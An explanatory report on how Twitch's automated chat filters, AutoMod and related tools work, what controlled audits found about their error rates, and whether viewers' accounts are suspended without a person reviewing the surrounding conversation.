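# Automated Moderation of Live-Stream Chat and Account Suspensions Without Human Review

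## Live chat, its moderators and the penalties an account can face

Live chat is the text conversation that runs beside a live video broadcast. Viewers type messages that everyone watching can read, and the person broadcasting (the streamer) answers aloud. Twitch, a live-streaming service that Amazon owns, has built its communities around this exchange. Twitch uses machine-learning software to look for messages that may break its rules. Some streamers and viewers say they lost their accounts over remarks that no person had read in context.

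In the simplest version of the complaint, a viewer who knows a streamer well makes a joke at the streamer's expense, and the streamer laughs and carries on. Later the viewer finds that Twitch has closed their account on every channel, not just this one. To find out whether anyone at Twitch read the joke and the conversation around it first, one has to know who can act on a chat message and what each of them can do to the sender's account.

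Chat is hard for both people and software to moderate. Messages are often only a few words long, and much of their meaning depends on what the streamer has just said or done on screen. Regular viewers share jokes that a newcomer would not recognise. They also use emotes, small pictures that stand for a mood or a running joke. Emotes that are harmless on their own can be insulting together, and Twitch's *Community Guidelines* prohibit emote combinations that dehumanise people.

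The speed of live chat makes moderation harder. Twitch's *Moderators are the sword. Now AutoMod is the shield* (2016) described how people sometimes read abusive messages before a moderator could remove them. In December 2016, Twitch launched AutoMod, a tool that holds suspect messages until the streamer or a moderator allows or denies them.

The fullest count of Twitch's chat dates from 2020. Users sent 57 billion messages that year, an average of about 1,800 a second, according to Strawhun (2021) in *Twitch releases transparency report outlining policy enforcement*. AutoMod and lists of blocked terms removed 160 million of them, and channel moderators removed another 47.4 million by hand. Together, these removals were between three and four messages in every thousand. The Verge's *Twitch introduces new depreciating strike program* gives a more recent measure of Twitch's scale, an audience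 of over 105 million users a month in September 2024.

### One message, layer by layer

In its first transparency report, Twitch divided safety into tiers. GameSpot's *Twitch Releases Its First Transparency Report, But Streamers Still Have Questions* lists them in order: rules for the whole service, moderation across the site, moderation within each channel, and a small set of tools for individual viewers. Suppose a streamer loses a match and a viewer types, "lose again and I'm coming over there to end you."

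The service-wide rules apply to this message wherever the viewer posts it, because they cover video, chat, private messages (which Twitch calls whispers) and accounts. They also allow more than one reading. Twitch has zero tolerance for explicit threats of violence and suspends accounts indefinitely for them. It treats implied physical threats as harassment and does not count friendly trash talk as a violation.

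The channel's own settings filter a message before other viewers see it. If the message contains a word the streamer has blocked, it does not appear. AutoMod checks it next, if the streamer has turned it on. Twitch's documentation for developers describes five levels of filtering, from 0 (none) to 4 (strongest), which a streamer can set separately for categories such as aggression, bullying and swearing. The preset level 2 puts aggression at 2, bullying at 1 and swearing at 0, so it filters hostility more strictly than coarse language. Twitch's *Assembling a Support Squad* advises new streamers to start from level 2. The documentation also gives developers two sample messages for testing the filter. AutoMod would let "butterflies and unicorns" through and stop "i hate you!", even though friends often say this to each other.

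If AutoMod holds the message, the streamer or a channel moderator decides whether it appears. Moderators are mostly volunteers whom the streamer picks from regular viewers, and a channel may have any number of them. They can also delete a message that is already in the chat, or ban its author from the chat temporarily or permanently. Twitch's moderation guide lists several settings that streamers can use when chat moves faster than moderators can read. Slow mode limits how often each person may write, another mode lets only the channel's followers chat, and a short delay lets moderators see messages before ordinary viewers do.

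It is harder to tell how many channels have a person in this position. GameSpot noted that 95% of channels had either human moderators or AutoMod by the end of 2020. But Twitch had begun that year to turn AutoMod on by default for new channels with no human moderator, where only the streamer is available to review held messages, while also streaming. AutoMod's reach was much narrower at first. In *AutoMod 2.0*, Petrocelli (2017) reported that it screened about 20% of Twitch chat.

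Viewers have the least power over a chat message. A viewer can report it to Twitch or block its author, which hides the author's messages only from that viewer.

A user's report takes the matter outside the channel to Twitch's own staff. In *Report March 2026*, a filing under the European Union's code of practice on disinformation, Twitch states that its Trust and Safety team reviews both user reports and signals from its automated detection models. It adds that in 2025 it responded to 85% of reports in under ten minutes. That figure measures response time and does not show how long anyone spent on a case or how much of the surrounding chat they read.

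### A held message, a channel ban and a suspension

People who complain of being "banned on Twitch" may mean any of three quite different things.

The mildest penalty is a held message. AutoMod keeps a single message out of the chat until someone allows or denies it, and its author can still use the account. YouTube's live chat has a similar feature, and the creator makes the final decision on whether to show a held message, according to YouTube's *Moderate live chat*.

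A streamer or the streamer's moderators can issue a channel ban, which shuts a person out of that channel's chat. A timeout is a temporary channel ban that lasts ten minutes unless the moderator sets another length. Neither affects what the person can do elsewhere on Twitch.

Twitch issues suspensions, which apply across the service. A streamer can lift a channel ban but not a suspension.

The distinction matters for judging complaints because channel penalties are far more common than penalties from Twitch. According to Strawhun, streamers and their moderators issued 6.2 million channel bans and 7.7 million timeouts in 2020, while Twitch took about 1.8 million enforcement actions of every kind, including warnings. Only 80,785 of Twitch's actions were for hateful conduct and harassment, the category that would most likely cover a joke gone wrong. These are counts of actions, not people, and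 they are six years old. Still, someone who reports a "Twitch ban" without details was more likely penalized by a channel's volunteers than by Twitch.

Moderation within a channel can affect whether Twitch suspends an account. A person who uses a second account to get around a channel ban risks a suspension, which can be indefinite. A moderator's action can also serve as evidence of an offence. Where a remark might be banter between friends, Twitch may wait for a sign that the target did not welcome it before intervening, and it accepts a timeout, a channel ban or a user report as such a sign. A zealous moderator could therefore supply that sign even if the streamer was not offended.

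A streamer's laughter helps the joking viewer a good deal under the harassment rule, for the reason just given, but it may not help at all under the hateful conduct rule, since Twitch says it will act on every instance, even when the report comes from a third party whom the remark did not target. Twitch permanently closes the account of anyone who claims to be under 13, even if the claim is "intended to be humorous", and its own example of a prohibited message is a familiar chat joke, "haHAA I'm 12 by the way". In the developer-forum thread *Chat bot banned from being "underage"*, a programmer complained that Twitch had closed his chat bot's account after the bot repeated a streamer's joke of this sort.

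Elsewhere the rules depend heavily on context. Twitch allows some slurs as terms of endearment when the intent is clear, lets people quote a slur to denounce it, and makes allowances for satire. It also lists intent and context among the factors it considers when reviewing reports. Applying these exceptions requires knowing who is speaking, to whom, and about what, which the message alone doesn't show. They protect an account holder only to the extent that a person or a capable system considers the rest of the conversation before imposing a penalty.

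### What a suspension takes away

People use the same Twitch account to watch, chat and stream. Malik (2026) reported in *Twitch is overhauling its suspensions policy* that, until February 2026, even a temporary suspension removed all of an account's access, including chat and logged-in viewing. A streamer suspended for a message in someone else's chat could therefore lose the use of their own channel, and their income from streaming, until the suspension ended.

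On 24 February 2026, Twitch announced that it was changing temporary penalties to depend on where the violation happens. A violation on stream now brings a streaming suspension, a violation in chat brings a chat suspension, and more severe violations bring both. Patterson (2026) gives the fullest account in *Twitch announces major change to bans with two new suspension types*, and Net Influencer's *Twitch Introduces Separate Streaming And Chatting Suspensions Under New Enforcement Framework* gives the same terms.

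| Penalty | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming suspension | Going live; all chat on the holder's own channel | Watching while logged in, chatting on other channels, account tools; viewers can still play old videos and clips |
| Chat suspension | Chatting on other people's channels | Streaming, watching, chatting on the holder's own channel |
| Both at once | Going live, chatting on other channels, all chat on the holder's own channel | Presumably watching and account tools, if the two penalties simply add up |
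| Indefinite suspension | All access to the platform | In most cases, an appeal |

Temporary suspensions still last between 24 hours and 30 days. An indefinite suspension has no end date and lasts unless Twitch reverses it.

The change is a large improvement for a streamer who breaks a rule in somebody else's chat, because a lesser violation no longer closes the streamer's own channel. It helps the viewer in the opening example much less, because that viewer lost the whole account, and the old all-or-nothing rule still applies to indefinite suspensions. Twitch prescribes the loss of the account for several of the offences that an ill-judged joke most resembles, including threats of violence and claims to be under 13. *The new frontier of platform policy*, a journal article on how platforms punish conduct outside their own services, lists damage to social ties, wellbeing and income among the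 harms of an indefinite suspension.

A violation can stay on an account's record long after the suspension for it ends. Before 2025, every violation counted permanently. In a post quoted by PC Gamer, Twitch conceded that minor infractions could add up over the years to an indefinite suspension, which affected longtime streamers most. Engadget's *Twitch community guideline violations will now disappear from accounts* reports that most minor violations now expire after 90 days and more serious ones after one or two years. Violations in the most serious categories, such as child safety and terrorism, never expire, according to Creator Handbook. Amazon Ads compares the scheme to points on a driving licence.

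Deltia's Gaming quotes Twitch as explaining that a user who breaks a rule in the same category before the earlier violation has expired gets a longer suspension, even if the new offence is no worse. Enough repeat violations can lead to an indefinite suspension, but a user suspended this way may apply for reinstatement after six months. Twitch has also run a pilot, described in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, in which users who score at least 80% on a quiz about the rule they broke can qualify for a shorter suspension.

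A mistaken short suspension still does harm after it ends, because the next violation brings a longer penalty while the first remains on record.

Alongside its 2026 announcement, Twitch also reported that only 2% of active users have ever been suspended and that 90% of those do not reoffend. If "active users" means something like the 105 million monthly users of 2024, 2% is roughly two million accounts. The 90% figure is weak evidence that the suspensions were deserved, because it would also include people who were suspended by mistake and had no habit of breaking rules.

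### What streamers answer for

Streamers can also be suspended over messages they did not write. Twitch expects them to use moderators, AutoMod, timeouts and channel bans against hateful conduct in their chat, and those who make no attempt to do so face suspension. Twitch promises not to suspend streamers who it finds are acting in good faith to remove other people's abuse.

The company began to enforce a version of this rule in January 2021. Mein-MMO's *Twitch streamer banned for ignoring his chat* reported soon afterwards that Twitch had permanently banned a streamer with about 70,000 followers for hateful content he had left unmoderated. According to the article, nobody outside Twitch knew how the company checked whether a streamer was moderating. It is hard to tell from a chat log whether a streamer acted in good faith, particularly in a small channel where the streamer is the only moderator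 and may not have seen the message.

After the 2026 split, a viewer's message can apparently still get a streamer suspended from streaming. Net Influencer describes the streaming suspension as the penalty for violations "while streaming or in related content", which seems to cover a chat the streamer fails to moderate. Streamers are also now responsible for more than Twitch's own chat. Twitch lets people who broadcast on several services at once show all their chats together on screen, and *Twitch introduces two new ban types, loosens multistreaming rules* (Mundia, 2026) reports that the streamer is liable for inappropriate content in the combined chat, whichever service it comes from. AutoMod holds messages only in Twitch's own chat, so a streamer who combines chats needs another way to catch messages from the other services.

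A streamer who denies a harmless joke disappoints one viewer, but one who leaves a hateful message in place can put the channel at risk. Streamers therefore have good reason to set AutoMod strictly and deny any message that looks doubtful. If a viewer's jokes keep disappearing from a channel, the cause may be the streamer's caution rather than a judgement by Twitch about the viewer's account.

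## How a text classifier judges a chat message

A streamer who sets AutoMod to its strictest level will block more abuse but also more harmless jokes, because of how classifiers work. A classifier is a program trained on messages that people have labelled as acceptable or not. It learns which word patterns tend to accompany violations, then scores each new message for how likely it is to break a given rule. Twitch publishes little about its own classifiers, but most chat filters follow these steps, and Twitch's developer documentation and outside research provide some details.

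### From words to a score

The simplest filter is a word list. Twitch lets streamers block any term of 2 to 500 characters. The filter ignores capital letters and word order, so an entry for "hi there" also blocks "there hi". With a wildcard symbol at the end, an entry for "shoot" also blocks "shoots" and "shooting". On a channel for a shooting game, that entry would block "nice shooting". Streamers can also list permitted terms. Both lists date from the 2017 version of AutoMod, according to Petrocelli.

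A classifier can also catch phrases nobody thought to list. It first splits the message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a row of numbers that reflects how people use it. *ToxiTwitch* (Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi, 2026) describes a system of this kind for Twitch chat. The system runs each message through Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta, to get a row of 4,096 numbers for each token, then averages these rows into one for the whole message. A simpler program, trained on labelled chat, uses that row to classify the message as toxic or not. The row doesn't record who sent the message or what came before it.

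Emotes make chat messages harder to classify because many exist on only one channel. Ansari and colleagues asked Llama 3 to explain 100 emotes available across Twitch, and it got 93 right. It could describe only 72 of the gaming streamer Loltyler1's 318 emotes and 145 of the political commentator HasanAbi's 736. Over 80% of the emotes in their sample of the two chats were channel-specific. Adding the closest well-known emotes to the model's input raised the share of correct flags from 64% to 74% on HasanAbi's channel and from 61% to 70% on Loltyler1's.

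A filter may score a message separately for each category of rule. AutoMod launched with four categories, which Twitch listed as identity, sexual language, aggressive speech and profanity. The developer documentation now lists eight, including separate settings for disability, misogyny, and race, ethnicity or religion. Twitch later announced a further category for sexual harassment, according to PC Gamer's *Twitch policy update clarifies exactly what it means by 'sexual harassment'*.

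Ansari and colleagues point out that a score from Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic text, reflects the model's confidence, not the severity of the remark. A mild insult in familiar words can therefore score higher than a frightening threat in unusual ones.

### Choosing a threshold and an action

Someone then has to set the threshold, which is the score a message must reach before the software acts. OWN3D, which makes a chatbot for streamers, has offered a small group of testers a feature that scores each message from 0 to 100%. The streamer sets a threshold for each of four actions: warning the sender, deleting the message, imposing a timeout and banning the sender from that chat. A cautious streamer might delete messages that score above 60% and never ban anyone automatically. Another streamer, using the same software and scores, might follow the example in OWN3D's guide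 and automatically ban anyone whose message scores above 70%.

A platform faces the same choice on a larger scale. It can use a score to hold a message, delete it, send it to a reviewer or penalise the account. AutoMod's documented response is to hold the message and tell the sender that moderators will look at it. Its filtering levels presumably change the threshold, although Twitch does not publish the scores behind them. In 2025 Twitch began testing a tool that lets streamers try phrases against their settings. Gaming Careers' *Twitch Gets Smart About Moderation* lists the tool's three possible results as allowed, held for review and blocked.

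*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) formally describes how AutoMod combines the results of several filters. Each filter returns 1 if it detects a violation in its category and 0 otherwise, and AutoMod flags the message if any active filter returns 1. Turning on another filter can therefore catch more abuse, but it also adds that filter's mistakes. If eight filters each wrongly flagged one acceptable message in 1,000, and never the same one, together they would wrongly flag eight in 1,000.

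### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive is an acceptable message that the classifier flags as a violation, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages it flags. Recall is the share of real violations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real violations. Precision matters most to someone whose message has just been flagged, and it depends heavily on how rare violations are.

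In a hypothetical chat of 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 break the rules. A classifier with 80% recall flags 800 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 acceptable messages, which is 999. Only about 44% of its 1,799 flags are correct, even though it leaves 99.9% of the acceptable messages alone. The table repeats the calculation for two other false-positive rates.

| Acceptable messages wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
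|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 9,990 | about 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 999 | about 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 800 | about 10 | about 99% |

Raising the threshold usually moves a classifier down the table, but at a price the table leaves out, because recall normally falls as well.

The result also depends on the assumption that one message in 1,000 breaks the rules. In 2020, filters and moderators removed about 3.6 of every 1,000 Twitch messages. If all the removed messages, and no others, broke the rules, precision would be about 74% at the middle error rate and 22% at the highest. But the removals include messages containing words that individual streamers disliked, so they are a poor count of violations of Twitch's own rules.

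Research tests that use equal numbers of abusive and ordinary messages can overstate a classifier's precision, the share of flagged messages that are abusive, in chats where abuse is rare. *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested four existing tools on 1,051 Twitch messages of each kind. The paper's table appears to have its precision and recall columns swapped, since the printed values are impossible for a test of that size. According to the text, the tools rarely flagged acceptable messages and caught about 55% of the abusive ones at best. With the columns switched back, Perspective API caught 39% of the abusive messages with 95% precision, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the ordinary ones. At those same rates, in a chat where one message in 1,000 is abusive, only about 2% of the flagged messages would be abusive.

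Ansari and colleagues tested an existing toxicity classifier in conditions closer to those of a real chat, running it on messages from the HasanAbi and Loltyler1 channels. Three people then labelled 500 flagged messages from each channel. They judged only 7.8% of those from HasanAbi's chat toxic, and 23% of those from Loltyler1's. The sample favoured messages with many emotes, which are probably harder than average to classify, and it covered only one stream per channel, from November 2022.

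Asking a language model for a second opinion was of limited help. Llama 3 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek judged the same messages without seeing any labelled examples. They caught between 81% and 90% of the toxic ones, but only 25% to 37% of their flags were correct. On HasanAbi's channel, Llama 3's figures work out to roughly 32 of 39 toxic messages caught and 74 acceptable messages wrongly flagged. Its accuracy was 84%, while a program that flagged nothing would have scored 92%. Both models have around eight billion parameters, which is small for 2026, so a larger one might well do better.

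### What one wrong flag costs

A hypothetical regular chat user who sends 30 acceptable messages a day will send 10,000 in less than a year. If the classifier has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance that they all pass is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore about 9.5%.

The same error rate gave about 99% precision in the table. A company could therefore accurately report that 99% of its flags were correct, even though its software had wrongly flagged nearly one in ten of the well-behaved users who chat the most.

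False flags do little harm if a flag only holds a message. The regular loses one joke, or waits a few seconds for a moderator to allow it. A streamer might sensibly accept a precision of 44%, or even 7%, to keep abuse off the screen, as long as the moderators can keep up with the held messages. But if a flag closes an account, the regular has a 9.5% chance of losing the ability to chat, and perhaps to stream, without having broken a rule.

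An error rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 570,000 wrong flags among the 57 billion messages sent on Twitch in 2020. That many held messages would be a nuisance, spread over a year and across every channel, but that many suspensions would equal almost a third of the 1.8 million enforcement actions of every kind that Twitch took that year.

The calculation for the regular assumes that errors on different messages are independent, but in real chat they are not. Someone whose catchphrase resembles a threat may set off the filter repeatedly, while someone with blander habits never does. Mistaken penalties would then fall mostly on people whose humour or dialect differs from the classifier's training examples.

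Having a person read flagged messages before any penalty would remove many of these errors with modest effort. In the first example, reviewers would read 1,799 messages instead of a million and could clear the 999 harmless ones, though how many they cleared would depend on what they saw besides the message itself.

### What context adds

In the earlier example, a viewer types "lose again and I'm coming over there to end you." Previous messages might show that half the chat has been making the same threat all evening. The streamer may have just invited it aloud. The game might be one in which players "end" each other every few minutes, and the viewer may be an old friend. Neither a classifier nor a human reviewer has any of this information if they receive only the text of the message.

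Moon and colleagues measured how much context helps people judge chat comments. They collected 4,583 comments that had prompted moderators to act, taken from the channels of leading English-language streamers in August and September 2022. They excluded comments moderated in under a second, which bots had probably handled. Three experienced viewers then tried to name the rule each comment had broken. When they saw only the comment, they could not identify a reason in 33% of cases. That figure fell to 8.5% when they could also read up to two minutes of preceding chat, and adding the video lowered it only to 7.5%. Reading the chat also raised the share of cases in which all three chose at least one rule in common from 54% to 75%. Human review is therefore less reliable when the reviewer cannot see the conversation.

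The researchers then trained models to tell moderated messages from unmoderated ones. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall into a single number, where 1 is a perfect score.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---:|
| The message alone | 0.70 |
| The message and the stream's category, usually the game | 0.77 |
| The message and the sender's other recent messages | 0.78 |
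| The message and the five messages just before it | 0.91 |
| The message and the first five messages of the two-minute log | 0.95 |

USC Viterbi's *Cooling Down the Hot Takes on Twitch* (2023) reported a 35% improvement, based on the rise from 0.70 to 0.95.

That gain is weaker evidence about misread jokes than it seems, because the test used equal numbers of moderated and unmoderated messages, and the moderated ones included spam and unwanted advice about how to play. Moon and colleagues suspect that the earliest messages helped most because the real offence often came well before the sender's last comment. If so, part of the improvement came from finding the offending remark rather than from recognising that a remark was friendly.

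Including earlier messages helped the models identify some kinds of violation but not others. The best score for harassment rose from 0.52 to 0.61, but the score for discrimination fell from 0.11 to 0.07 or lower. The researchers attribute this fall to the offence usually being in the wording of the message itself.

### What context costs in delay

Reading earlier messages need not delay chat, because they are already available when a new message arrives. Models in the 2023 study did best with roughly 15 to 20 earlier messages, and the channels it covered averaged about 316 messages a minute, so 20 messages made up less than four seconds of chat. Reading that many takes more computing power, since the filter may have to process about twenty times as much text for each new message. Tencer, Evans and Ren report in *Scaling ML workflows for real time moderation challenges at Twitch* that Twitch's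 safety models receive up to thousands of requests a second.

Ansari and colleagues report that their combined system needs 60 milliseconds per message on a single processor core. That is surprisingly fast for a system that begins with an eight-billion-parameter model, and other researchers should check it. On streams from days it had not seen, the system had a precision of 61% to 63% and a recall of 87% to 88%. The recall is probably too high, because the test used equal numbers of messages that the system had flagged and passed. In an ordinary chat, passed messages would far outnumber flagged ones and so would contain more of the abuse.

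Using the streamer's speech is harder because software has to transcribe it and then find the relevant remark, possibly from an hour earlier. *LiveLongBench* (2025) tested language models on long transcripts of live streams. The best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 66.7 overall, compared with 76.3 for people. On tasks that required finding particular information, it scored 65.8, compared with 92.1 for people. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

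Context about relationships is also available, at least to a channel's own moderators. Streams Charts (2025) describes tools that show them a chatter's past messages and bans on the channel, along with other moderators' notes. Even that record may not show whether a crude remark was welcome. In its sexual harassment policy, Twitch invites people penalised for "mutual, consensual comments" to appeal, so in those cases the missing context may reach a reviewer only after the penalty.

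A filter that holds messages before they appear can't use the streamer's laugh as evidence that a message was a joke, because the streamer hasn't seen it yet. A decision about the sender's account can usually wait the few seconds until the streamer reacts, or even a day. A platform has a good case for acting at once when automated accounts are flooding a channel with abuse, but much less reason to hurry over a single doubtful joke from a regular viewer.

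### What Twitch has disclosed about its own systems

The public record is most complete for AutoMod, which it describes as a tool for handling messages. When AutoMod holds a message, Twitch sends the moderator's software the text, category, level and time. The moderator can reply "allow" or "deny", and neither reply suspends the sender's account. Shukla and colleagues audited AutoMod and found serious errors, both in blocking harmless messages and in letting harmful ones through. They also suspected that a separate service-wide filter removes some messages before they reach AutoMod, but they inferred this from messages that disappeared.

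Smart Detection adapts to a channel by learning from its moderators' actions. Twitch was still testing it at the time of the audit, and Shukla and colleagues left it out because it needs a history of human decisions. Such a tool would presumably copy the moderators' bad habits too. In the 2023 study, even viewers who could see the chat and video found no reason for about one in fourteen of the moderators' actions.

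In 2022 Twitch completed its purchase of Spirit AI, which had built a language-processing system. GamesIndustry.biz's *Twitch updates measures to clamp down on child grooming* reported that the system would help Twitch detect harms "of all kinds in written text". Twitch deliberately gave no further detail, so it is unclear whether the system scores ordinary chat or what happens when a message scores high.

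Suspicious User Detection comes closest to an automatic penalty, though it assesses accounts rather than the wording of messages. Twitch launched it in late 2021 to find people who return to a channel under a new name after being banned from it. According to the BBC's *Twitch unleashes AI tool to spot banned users*, the model compares an account's behaviour and other characteristics with those of banned accounts, and marks some accounts as "possible" or "likely" evaders. A possible evader's messages appear as normal while moderators monitor the account. According to Silicon Republic, only the streamer and moderators see messages from a likely evader, and they can then lift the restriction or ban the person from the channel.

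Reports differ on whether the tool can ban anyone by itself. Silicon Republic reports that it does not outright ban the accounts it flags, which Twitch attributed to the risk of false positives. But PC Gamer's *Twitch's new 'machine learning' ban evasion detector will be switched on* reports that streamers can choose an automatic ban as the most extreme setting. Both can be true if the tool bans accounts only when a streamer has chosen that setting. The ban covers one channel. Twitch can suspend an account for evading a channel ban, but none of these descriptions mentions a "likely" mark leading to a suspension without a person's decision.

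The public descriptions of AutoMod, Smart Detection, Spirit AI's system and Suspicious User Detection do not say that any of them can suspend an account across Twitch. This does not prove that no automated system does so, and Taylor's *Viewers suspect Twitch of using AI to issue permanent bans* describes users who suspect a "hidden" AI of issuing permanent bans. Amazon Ads tells advertisers that machine learning continuously scans live video and chat, "identifying and blocking unsafe behavior", and that teams of moderators review violations. Amazon Ads does not say whether "blocking" ever applies to accounts, or whether the moderators' review comes before or after it.

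## What controlled tests of chat filters have found

A streamer can see which messages AutoMod holds in their own channel, but not whether those decisions are typical. Researchers can find out with a controlled test, in which they choose the messages, know in advance which are hateful, and record what the filter does with each. Shukla and colleagues published the most detailed independent test of AutoMod in July 2025.

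Their audit measured how well AutoMod chooses which messages to hold. It did not measure suspensions, which Twitch says AutoMod plays no part in. The audit is still relevant to the complaints because it shows how well Twitch's best-documented text filter interprets remarks, and because Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' accounts during the work.

### Three bots in a private channel

The researchers surveyed the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts. They wanted a private space where no outsider would see the hateful messages, and a filter with adjustable settings, preferably one built on machine learning. Reddit and Discord offered private spaces but no built-in model for judging offensive text. Twitch offered both, and it also tells moderators which category of rule led AutoMod to hold a message.

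The test used three bots. One posted messages in a private channel, keeping below Twitch's limit of 20 messages every 30 seconds. Another watched the chat as a viewer and recorded every message that appeared. The third read the feed that Twitch sends to moderators' software, which lists held messages and marks the offending words. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team sent about 300,000 messages, using some 107,000 comments under various settings. They tested only the four hate speech filters, which cover disability; misogyny; race and religion; and sexuality and gender. They usually set these filters to the strictest level.

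The comments came from four collections that other researchers had built for testing hate-speech classifiers:

- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains social media posts that people rated for offensiveness. For the main results, Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if every rater found it offensive.
- DynaHate contains messages that trained writers composed to fool classifiers.
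- ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The hateful ones mostly work by implication.
- The Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) contains tweets from hate communities and their followers that demean a group through stereotype or insinuation.

| Collection | Hateful messages caught (recall) | Harmless messages let through | Flags that were correct (precision) |
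|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SBIC | 19% | 91% | 42% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 59% | 54% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 98% | 86% |
| IHC | 6% | 97% | 70% |
| Overall | 22% | 84% | 56% |

AutoMod missed almost four in five hateful messages and wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones. Results varied widely between collections. AutoMod caught the most hate in DynaHate, but it also flagged 41% of that collection's harmless messages, so it did no better than chance at telling the two apart. On the two collections of veiled hate, it wrongly flagged few harmless messages because it flagged very few messages at all.

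Swear words seem to explain much of this pattern. The researchers used a language model to look for them in the messages that AutoMod misjudged. Nearly 90% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed contained no swear words, while 73% of the DynaHate messages that it wrongly flagged contained at least one.

AutoMod also did worse than seven general-purpose language models on a sample of 10,000 messages. The researchers gave those models Twitch's rules on hateful conduct but no labelled examples. The test compared accuracy but not speed, and a chat filter also has to be fast.

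### Whether AutoMod takes context into account

To test whether AutoMod uses conversational context, Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful SBIC posts by themselves, and AutoMod blocked 35. When they mixed the same posts with 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35. Changing the order of the messages also made no difference. They conclude that AutoMod does not take into account the conversation around a message.

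That is probably right, but the harmless posts were unrelated to the hateful ones, so a person reading the whole chat would have had no reason to judge the hateful ones differently. A better test would send one ambiguous line, such as "I'm coming over there to end you", once after a friendly exchange and once after a hostile one.

To test what AutoMod reacts to within a message, the researchers took 110 hateful SBIC posts that it had missed, none of which contained slurs, and replaced the ordinary name of the group with a slur for it. AutoMod then caught all 110. The published examples are demeaning jokes about Black people, Muslims and Jews that were just as hostile in meaning without the slurs. The audit also found that altered wording can lower detection, even when a human reader would still understand the message.

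AutoMod also flagged most of the harmless statements in a test by Shukla and colleagues. Twitch's exception for slurs used as endearments also covers empowering uses. The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases from SBIC and asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to write ten positive or educational statements around each. One says that all LGBTQ people should live freely, and another calls ISIS a terrorist organisation and urges people to learn about the danger. With the filters at "some filtering", the middle of AutoMod's five levels, AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the statements. At the maximum level it flagged 98.5%. These percentages would correspond to 179 and 197 of the 200 requested statements.

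The researchers picked the phrases by hand from a collection full of offensive posts, so neither figure is an error rate for friendly talk in general. Some of the phrases would make a human moderator hesitate too, such as one in a statement where the speakers proudly call themselves "strong independent bitches". With only 20 phrases, a handful of words that always set off the filter could account for much of the result. Still, when a statement contained a phrase that set off AutoMod, AutoMod almost always filtered the statement, despite the harmless words around the phrase.

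Raising the filter from the middle level to the maximum caught little more veiled hate. On the IHC messages, recall rose from 6.31% to 6.42%, or about seven more messages out of 6,000. In the test with harmless statements, the same change wrongly flagged about 18 more out of 200. The two tests used different messages, so they don't show how many harmless messages would be wrongly flagged for each additional abusive one caught.

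### Messages that never reached AutoMod

Some messages never appeared in the chat, and AutoMod did not report holding them. When the researchers sent a few of these by hand, Twitch blocked them at an earlier stage. Most of the missing messages contained particular slurs, and variants of the n-word appeared close to 800 times. Shukla and colleagues therefore suspect that Twitch has a pre-filter, a service-wide block that relies on a list of banned words. When they turned AutoMod's filters off, 0.18% of the hateful IHC messages, about 11, still failed to get through, which supports this explanation.

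The suspected pre-filter seems to account for much more of the detection of some kinds of hate than of others. Shukla and colleagues put its share at 54.8% for hate about sexuality and gender, 22% for race and religion, and 1.5% for misogyny. These are apparently shares of the messages Twitch caught, because overall recall for sexuality and gender was only 17.5%. With the race and religion filter switched off, the pre-filter accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people, but only 6.1% for Jews and 8.6% for Muslims. A blocklist gives the most protection to groups whose abusers tend to use a few notorious words.

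A moderator who knows the sender can allow a message held by AutoMod, but a pre-filtered message never reaches a moderator. If the researchers are right, Twitch automatically blocks some chat messages across the whole service without input from anyone in the channel. The audit does not indicate whether such a block counts against the sender's account.

### The researchers' banned accounts

Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' bots, often permanently, even though the bots kept to the posting limits. The researchers had to create at least 30 accounts to finish the work. They guessed that anti-fraud measures were responsible for the bans.

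These bans are the audit's only evidence of what happens to accounts, and they are hard to interpret. Shukla and colleagues call them inaccurate, presumably because the bots were not fraudulent. But the bots posted large amounts of hate speech, which Twitch forbids, and the researchers acknowledge breaking its terms of service. Some accounts also used disposable phone numbers, which could look suspicious regardless of what the messages said.

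The test channels were private and nobody outside the team saw the messages, so other viewers can hardly have reported them. An automated signal probably drew Twitch's attention to the accounts, although a member of staff may still have looked at each one before banning it. Shukla and colleagues do not describe a comparison group of bots that sent only harmless messages at the same pace from the same kinds of account. If Twitch had banned those bots too, the hateful content would have been a less likely reason for the bans.

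The bans therefore offer at most weak evidence to a viewer who lost an account over a joke. They show that Twitch can detect and ban an account without a complaint from another user, but not that the wording of a message was the cause or that nobody reviewed the decision.

### Why the error rates don't carry over to ordinary chat

Most Twitch messages are much easier to judge than the ones in the audit. For *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) collected about 20 million messages from 4,452 gaming streams broadcast between June 2024 and November 2025. More than a third of the messages were a single word. A language model that was also given the previous ten seconds of chat labelled 2.4% of the messages toxic. DynaHate, by contrast, was designed to mislead classifiers, and 54% of its messages are hateful.

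AutoMod can't be wrongly holding anything close to 16% of ordinary messages, because in 2020 AutoMod and streamers' own lists of blocked terms together removed only about 0.3% of all Twitch messages, including those that deserved removal. Twitch may have changed the software since, and many channels use weaker settings than the audit did or leave AutoMod off, but those differences would have to explain a more than fiftyfold gap.

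AutoMod's low recall is harder to dismiss. It caught only 19% of the hateful SBIC posts, which were real posts that every rater found offensive. AutoMod may catch a larger share of abuse in practice, because abuse in a fast chat is probably blunter than abuse in a longer social media post, but nobody outside Twitch has measured the difference.

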